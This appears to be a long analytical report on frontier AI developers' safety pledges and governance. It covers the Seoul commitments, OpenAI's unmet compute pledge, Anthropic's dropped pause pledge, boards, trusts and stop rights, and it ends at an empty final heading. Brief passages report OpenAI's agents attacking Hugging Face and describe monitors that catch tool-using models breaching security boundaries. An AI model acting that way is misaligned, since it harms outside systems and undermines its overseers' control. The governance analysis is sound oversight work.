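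A deadline makes it easier to tell whether a pledge changed what companies did. If several companies publish a certain kind of document for the first time just before the date they promised it by, the pledge is a likely reason.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute) by the February 2025 AI summit in France. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

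When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. xAI had published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and according to Gallagher the fuller version came six months late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies that December, while 20 had agreed to have one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising Mistral to publish a full framework, and it found that Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had none.

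Mistral's view that its customers should choose their own safety controls is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the company signed a promise to publish a framework.

The Seoul promise changed little for the leading developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not, and all three published their first ones in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Some of them might have done so eventually, but they are unlikely to have all picked the same month by chance. The pledge therefore probably produced several documents, with little burden on the companies. xAI's experience with its 50% limit suggests that publishing a framework does not ensure that a company will follow it.

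### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips that developers need to train and run models. Researchers and product teams compete for these chips, so OpenAI was promising to give up something valuable.

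The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would have later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. The wording is also unclear about whether the team would get the 20% in each of the four years or in instalments.

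The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then broke it up. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited several people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised share. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this, and people who leave in frustration may remember selectively. Still, Leike made his complaint under his own name, and the anonymous accounts agree with it.

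OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was spreading the group's work across its research efforts. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version would cover much more work, including ordinary content filters, so OpenAI could keep it without devoting any computing resources to the problem the original promise addressed.

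The 20% pledge is the most informative of the broken promises because it would have been so expensive to keep. OpenAI's managers decided every month how to divide the chips, and no outsider had the right to see the accounts. OpenAI's score in the Wang study does not reflect the failure, because the pledge was not among the White House commitments and the failure came to light through the kind of evidence the study excluded.

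### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety evaluations they had carried out. The text gave no deadline, but a report is most useful on the day people start using the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A Google executive said in TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the report when the model became generally available. A short report followed in mid-April, but outside experts complained that it contained too little detail for them to judge the testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google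 DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

Google's explanation is less convincing because the "experimental" model was available to more than a few people, and the label makes no difference to someone who wants to misuse it. Nobody has shown that Google skipped the tests, but it kept others from checking them for three weeks.

Something similar happened on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that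 Google had carried out further tests before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers from the timing and scores that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google has not confirmed this.

Writing a report costs very little compared with training a model, so when a report is missing at launch, the reason probably has more to do with schedules than money. A product team that is ready to release has little reason to wait for a document if nobody can make it wait.

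### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each tied to what a model could do. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

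Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

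Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that people worry about most.

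Anthropic's main reason was the collective-action problem with pausing alone, which its research institute raised again that June. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and more powerful models had come out by the time slower laboratory studies ended. Anthropic also thought that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build, and that the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness.

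Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave another reason for the change. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But promises of this type still have a serious fault, because the people who measure the danger work for the company that would have to stop.

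Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what it had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the company could always revise the policy and had said so, though he admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The change followed the policy's procedure, in which the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose revisions and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board could have refused, but the people who felt the pressure to drop the pledge also drafted its replacement.

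Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They also value the new public list of safety goals and the new reports, due every three to six months, on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But Williams and Freund concede that dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it still largely evaluates its own work.

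Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge based on a forecast. Defenders can say that it is better to change a rule before a crisis than during one. But the strongest safety pledge in the industry never led to the decision it was written for.

The change also gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by openly rewriting a pledge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the revision, but they ranked the company first and gave it a C+, the same grade it received the winter before the change. Anthropic might have earned a B with the old policy, and the grade doesn't show whether researchers quit over the change. But if the critics who watch these policies most closely still rank the company first, its customers and recruits probably haven't punished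 it much.

When Anthropic did postpone a large training run in November 2026, the pledge had been gone for nine months.

### When a framework led to a costly step

Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's policy called for these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out. It tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for material on such weapons.

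Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that an earlier version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. That much extra computing would matter to a company short of chips, although Anthropic later described the cost of the whole ASL-3 package as reasonable.

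Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with its policy, and the circumstances support this account. The evidence on Opus 4 was ambiguous, so managers looking for an excuse could have concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but they applied the safeguards. Some other developers have since adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons, so the practice may have spread from Anthropic.

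The changelog in Anthropic's policy shows that on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model hardly affected it. This may be correct, but managers still relaxed the standard just before they had to meet it.

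Anthropic's limits on military use had a more visible cost, the loss of a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute, which recounts this, also reports that journalists asked Amodei about his company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company can therefore give up revenue to defend a limit and still not know whether a customer respects it.

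OpenAI's framework had a weaker effect in February 2026 and apparently a stronger one in September. In February the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

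On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in the framework, for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Two days later, the company began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI held back an ability that security firms would have paid for, but it is unclear how much revenue it lost, since many customers wanted Astra for other work.

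It is also unclear how much of this restraint came from the framework. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group, so the limits were management's choice, and managers had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company had paused some training in August. Earlier in the summer, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a new public model, within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's managers could therefore expect the government to step in if they released Astra's full cyber functions to everyone.

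That spring, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, and released a safeguarded successor to the public only in June. Yet version 3.0 of its policy, as Williams and Freund note, no longer mentioned cyber operations. Since Anthropic acted much as OpenAI later did, but without a cyber threshold, OpenAI would probably have limited Astra even if its framework had never mentioned hacking.

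## The power to appoint and remove directors

Managers nearly always decided whether AI developers kept or dropped their pledges. The people who choose a company's directors don't vote on these decisions, but they can influence who makes them. Anthropic gives part of the power to choose directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, a nonprofit holds all of that power. The nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

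### How choosing directors is meant to work

Directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the company, so whoever picks the directors is two steps away from a decision about a model. The power can still affect that decision, because the chooser can pick directors who already care about safety, and directors may act differently when they know who can remove them. Picking good directors takes sound judgement at the time of appointment, but a threat to remove them works only if the chooser knows what the directors are doing. The chooser can therefore face the same problem Aghion and Tirole describe, in which an overseer knows too little to overrule anyone.

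When Anthropic presented its trust in 2023, it argued that the general public would bear much of the harm from a disaster but, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain over the risks a company imposes on it. Even a public benefit corporation's directors aren't accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder", which would elect directors without sharing in the profits.

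The trust changes only who elects and removes some of the directors. Stockholders are still the only people who can sue the directors. The rule against a financial stake applies to the trustees, and Anthropic has not said that it also applies to the directors they elect.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to prepare for extreme events and didn't expect them to get involved in everyday business. For example, it wanted them to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

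### How Anthropic divides the votes

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 separates votes from money. NDTV Profit describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing "Class T" directors, and generally nothing else |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders control | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors |
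| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| A | Public investors | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share |

Classes T, F and E carry no economic rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, which it cannot sell and which the five trustees vote as a unit. There is also only one Class F share, and a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six co-founders to agree with him.

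Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing them requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The frequent press claim that the trust controls a majority of the board therefore needs qualification.

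The trust had a stronger position just before the listing. In 2023 it could appoint one of the five directors, on a schedule that would eventually give it three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who helped design the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the company's charter, reports that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust could fill four of them without anyone's consent.

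One of those four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break most ties. For more than four months, the trustees did not have the board majority they were entitled to. They may have been slow to find a candidate, but if they had expected a conflict with management, they would have hurried to fill the seat.

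The new seventh seat can decide whether the board dismisses the chief executive. If all seven directors vote, four have to be in favour, and the trust can choose only three who would be. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trust can't replace that person without the founders' committee. The founders can't fill the seat alone either, since the trust makes the nomination, but they may not need to fill it to keep the chief executive. If the two sides don't agree on anyone, the board can split three to three and the motion fails.

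The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires an independent nominating committee. According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's formal control of the board therefore legally permits an arrangement that helps the founders limit the trust.

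### What the trust can block

Published descriptions of the trust's powers are narrower than the veto some accounts imply. In one such account, Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Harvard Law School professor Jesse Fried says that management and investors now need "buy-in from the Trust or the directors it appoints".

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Loops gives two examples from the charter, which Anthropic amended in September 2026: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The trustees also advise the board and leadership, and the board consults them before it changes the company's safety framework. Notice and consultation give the trustees time to object, but managers can still go ahead.

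The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, even once it had its full powers (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The only thing the amended charter clearly let the trust refuse was the conversion of its own share into ordinary stock.

The trust has no known right to block a training run or a release. Trustees who wanted to stop one would have to hear about it, persuade or replace the three directors they control, and find a fourth vote on the board. That might work for a decision that takes months, such as selling the company, but a release could be over before the new directors had been briefed.

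Even a secure majority of directors might not have been enough for some decisions. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust could elect.

### Who can change or abolish the trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the trust with either the board or the stockholders, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power.

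The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that nobody can judge this provision without knowing how large a majority of shareholders it requires, which Anthropic did not disclose when it announced the trust. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways, was not public either.

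Fried thinks the override, which he calls a "kill switch", makes the arrangement workable because trustees who know that investors can remove them will back down before they do serious damage. He was speaking in June, before the public knew about the founders' 50.1%. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors can't use the override without them. With a 75% threshold, for example, the outside investors' 49.9% would fall short, while the founders would need only about half of the other votes. The override would then protect the founders from the trustees more than it protected investors from either group. If the founders' special votes don't count, Fried's analysis still holds.

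Under Anthropic's plans, once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. This makes a hostile takeover slower. If somebody who doesn't share the mission got hold of the Class T stock, the charter would still require directors to follow its public-benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so a lot would depend on who the directors were.

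### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler and looks much stronger on paper. Gioino reports that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint every director since the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. No founder or investor has to consent. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release without replacing anyone.

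But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so when the Foundation appoints the company's directors, most of its own directors are appointing themselves. One advantage over Anthropic's trust is that the people with the formal power hear from managers directly and see the same papers as the rest of the board. The disadvantage is that if the company's board makes a mistake, such as approving a dangerous release, the people who could replace its directors are mostly the people who made the mistake.

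According to Gioino, Altman selected the current board. Fried thinks its members are legally about as free to act against investors as their predecessors were in 2023, though he doubts they will do anything drastic soon. He is more worried about their successors, since a governance structure has to work for decades, with people nobody has met yet. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he also wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to relax the 2025 terms.

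### Five days in November 2023

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the board's directors had no legal duty to increase profits for investors, and Altman had helped to design the structure. These directors were as free as any to put a mission ahead of money.

Helen Toner, then a director, has given the fullest account of what went wrong. She says in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* that Altman did not tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT, and that he lied to other directors while trying to push her off the board. According to her account in Gizmodo, two executives told the board in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman, and brought screenshots as evidence. Toner was on the losing side of the dispute,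 so her account may be biased, but it explains why the directors felt they could no longer supervise him.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid". It appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

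Accounts differ on whether safety concerns drove the board's decision to fire Altman, which people often remember as a fight between safety and profit. Gioino writes that they reportedly played some part, but Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a board can remove a popular chief executive than of whether it could have stopped a particular model. But trust also affects safety, because a board that can't believe what the chief executive tells it will struggle to judge whether a model is safe.

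The board had all the formal authority it needed. Nobody had to win a lawsuit or change a charter to defeat it.

### Why the board lost, and what that means for Anthropic

Weak communication is the easiest explanation to act on. The board's brief statement gave employees nothing to weigh against the loss of a leader they liked. Toner also said during the crisis that OpenAI's collapse could be "consistent with the mission", which was unlikely to win over people whose jobs were at stake. She later described the remark as a response to intimidation by a company lawyer. The evidence she described the following year might have persuaded some employees, but the directors may have withheld it to protect the executives who had come forward.

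Anthropic's trustees could decide in advance what they would publish if they ever removed a director. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Anthropic will have to reveal more as a listed company because investors will ask more questions. Even a good explanation of a removal would help only if the people who heard it were free to act on it.

OpenAI had little independence because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, but it could still put pressure on the board by offering OpenAI's entire workforce jobs and the chips to continue their work. Anthropic's Class N shares, which deny strategic partners a general vote, would not have reduced this pressure.

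Anthropic's money may help more. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going* reports that the company has about $250 billion to draw on after its listing, so no investor could cut off its cash within a week. But NDTV Profit puts its cloud liabilities at $750 billion, three times as much. A board in conflict with management would still need the company's cloud suppliers to be patient.

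Employees' equity gave them a direct reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal threatened a company valuation of more than $80 billion. Anthropic's listing could weaken or strengthen this motive. Insiders other than the founders were able to sell about 315 million shares from the first day of trading, worth roughly $26 billion at the offer price, and an employee who has already sold has less to lose. Those who still hold shares can see immediately how much a boardroom fight is costing them. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them care less about the share price, but at OpenAI in 2023, employees other than the founders turned a few directors' vote into a crisis.

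OpenAI's board also had no successor whom the staff would accept. Finding one would be harder at Anthropic. Its seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so a founder might refuse to replace Amodei, and an outsider would lack the founders' standing with the researchers. Trustees who wanted a candidate ready would have to look for one in secret while advising the leaders they might replace.

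One episode can't show which of these causes was decisive, and they reinforced one another. Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, since a threat by 700 people to resign is much weaker if they have nowhere to go together. If so, better communication alone would not have saved the board.

During that week, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Israel's answer was reassuring for investors, but if the trust can never bring about the dismissal of a chief executive, a chief executive who stops being careful has little to fear from it.

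### The argument that profit wins in the end

Soon after Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that a company serious about its social purpose has to constrain both its investors and its executives, which ordinary corporate governance does not do. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports that he also thinks inventive structures will have difficulty containing the profit motive. Tallarita calls this tendency "amoral drift", a term he borrows from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales.

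Gadinis uses Twitter to show how an ordinary company can drift. Even if its directors had believed that Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, Gadinis thinks that refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Control could therefore go to the highest bidder without any director being greedy. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other considerations against such an offer, but they still have to want to do so.

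At OpenAI the pressure came from people who could withdraw their money or labour, and it continued after 2023. In a lecture on OpenAI's changes of legal form, Gadinis (2026) sums up the 2025 conversion as "Mission authority yields to capital". That fairly describes what happened to the earlier directors, but it may be too strong for a company whose nonprofit can still appoint the whole board.

Tallarita's most serious warning is that a safety-minded board would be too late to "pull the plug" if an AI system became uncontrollable. He concludes that corporate governance can help during a transition but can't replace government regulation of catastrophic risks in the long term.

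Anthropic's founders might reply that their 50.1% is the kind of barrier that OpenAI lacked. No group of outside investors can vote them down, and a low share price can't force them to change course while they have plenty of cash. This meets half of Tallarita's demand, because the founders' share constrains investors. But the founders are also executives, and on the new board they are better protected from the trust than they were in October. As the company raised money, power moved from the trust to the founders, not to investors. Anthropic's caution therefore depends even more on what seven people want, which is also the weakness of a safety pledge.

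*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) warns of the opposite danger, that guardians of a mission will use their power badly. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion in the following months, though other things may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted, and it later spun off its ice cream business.

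Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. He thinks the attempt to make the company safer made it less safe, because the directors who distrusted Altman are gone, Altman is still there, and many safety researchers have left. He may be right, but OpenAI's later failure to give its safety team the promised computing power also gave people a reason to leave. Nobody knows how the company would have treated safety if the board had never acted.

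Tallarita and Fried disagree about what investors deserve, but in both open confrontations among their examples, the side with the money won. Fried expects guardians whom investors can remove to back off when investors strongly object. Trustees who do so will avoid the fate of OpenAI's directors, but they will have the least influence over the decisions that cost investors the most, probably including a long delay to a valuable model.

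One could object that two defeats are very little evidence. By Fried's count, only three companies have set up guardians who can override investors in this way, and Anthropic's have not yet had a serious conflict. Open conflicts are also a biased sample, because successful influence tends to be quiet. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades, during which Unilever may have given way on many small things.

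There is little sign so far that Anthropic's trust has quietly influenced the company. The three directors it had chosen by October 2026 were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Managers are likely to take such people seriously, but none of them made his career in AI safety, so they rely heavily on the company's own experts to judge how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the board agreed after consulting the trust, and no trustee is known to have objected. Trustees may have changed other plans before they became public, but nobody has yet identified a decision that Anthropic made differently because of them.

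### Trustees and founders who answer to nobody

Even a trust with real power would raise the question of who controls the trustees. Fried and Reiter object that "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit, using other people's money. The description fits Anthropic's trustees fairly well because they elect one another, which weakens the check that one-year terms might provide. The sceptical post on the trust quotes a passage in which the trust's lawyers say that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but the lawyers do not list the people the trust exists to protect.

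The founders answer to even fewer people, because shareholders can't outvote them on general matters and the trust can't remove the directors they elect. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, tells Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about how to measure "public benefit". If she is right, sincerity offers little protection, because founders who don't realize they are mistaken would see no reason to let anyone correct them.

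The objection is weaker for investors after the listing than before it, because they bought the shares despite the prospectus's warning that the company might give up profitable opportunities for its mission. Giving investors more power would not make the company answer to the public either, since they can lose only what they paid for their shares and have a financial reason to accept risks that fall on other people.

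## The power to stop a release or a training run

A stop right lets its holder block or halt a model's training, internal use or release. This is a faster and more direct way to influence a model than choosing directors. The best-documented stop right in the industry belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its most important training and also held back a new model. Managers spoke for the company each time, and it is unclear what part the committee played.

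### Who can say no at OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out who decides what. Staff test each major model before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests.

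OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. OpenAI wrote in the appendix that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so a release can go ahead if the members run out of time or can't agree.

The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the same person may renew. The group can influence a decision, but it has no right to stop a release or a training run, and its members depend for reappointment on the person they advise.

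The Safety and Security Committee started out weak too. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from that September, it became an independent board committee with authority to delay a release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI launched that month, and arranged to get regular reports on later models.

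*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* describes the committee's authority to delay or halt unsafe releases as a key condition of OpenAI's 2025 agreements with regulators in California and Delaware, which allowed the company to adopt its present legal form. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to remove this authority than to rewrite one of its own policies.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Safety and Security Committee |
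|---|---|---|---|
| **Release of a model** | Recommends | Decides | Can delay or halt it |
| **Training and internal use** | Recommends | Decides | Can review decisions and demand reports; the full board may reverse a decision |

The committee's power is clearest over releases and less direct over training, although a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. The committee also has limited control over the rules it oversees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lets executives and senior safety staff propose changes. Important changes go to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

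OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes safety reviews at each stage from training onward. The committee oversees decisions, which "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" apparently lets managers choose when to consult the group.

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality may encourage managers to be frank with the committee, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the committee simply approves whatever managers propose.

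In the summer of 2026, staff at lower levels gained a more practical power to stop work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that automated monitors now watch models that use tools during training and testing. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas uncertainty in the Safety Advisory Group need not delay a release. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. These measures apply to individual experiments and don't let staff decide whether the company should build the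 model.

### Who can say no at other developers

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough and whether to release it. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need permission from either. The officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders. He probably understands the models better than any outside director could, but he also belongs to the small group that now holds most of the general shareholder votes.

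Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The committee can stop a release or a training run only if the board's resolution or the bylaws give it that power. A duty to oversee risk would not be enough.

Google DeepMind's safety framework leaves approval to internal bodies such as its Responsibility and Safety Council, whose members are company leaders. Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to senior managers. xAI's 2025 framework relies on "risk owners", employees responsible for dealing with particular risks. None of these frameworks lets an outsider block a release.

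### What a stop right needs

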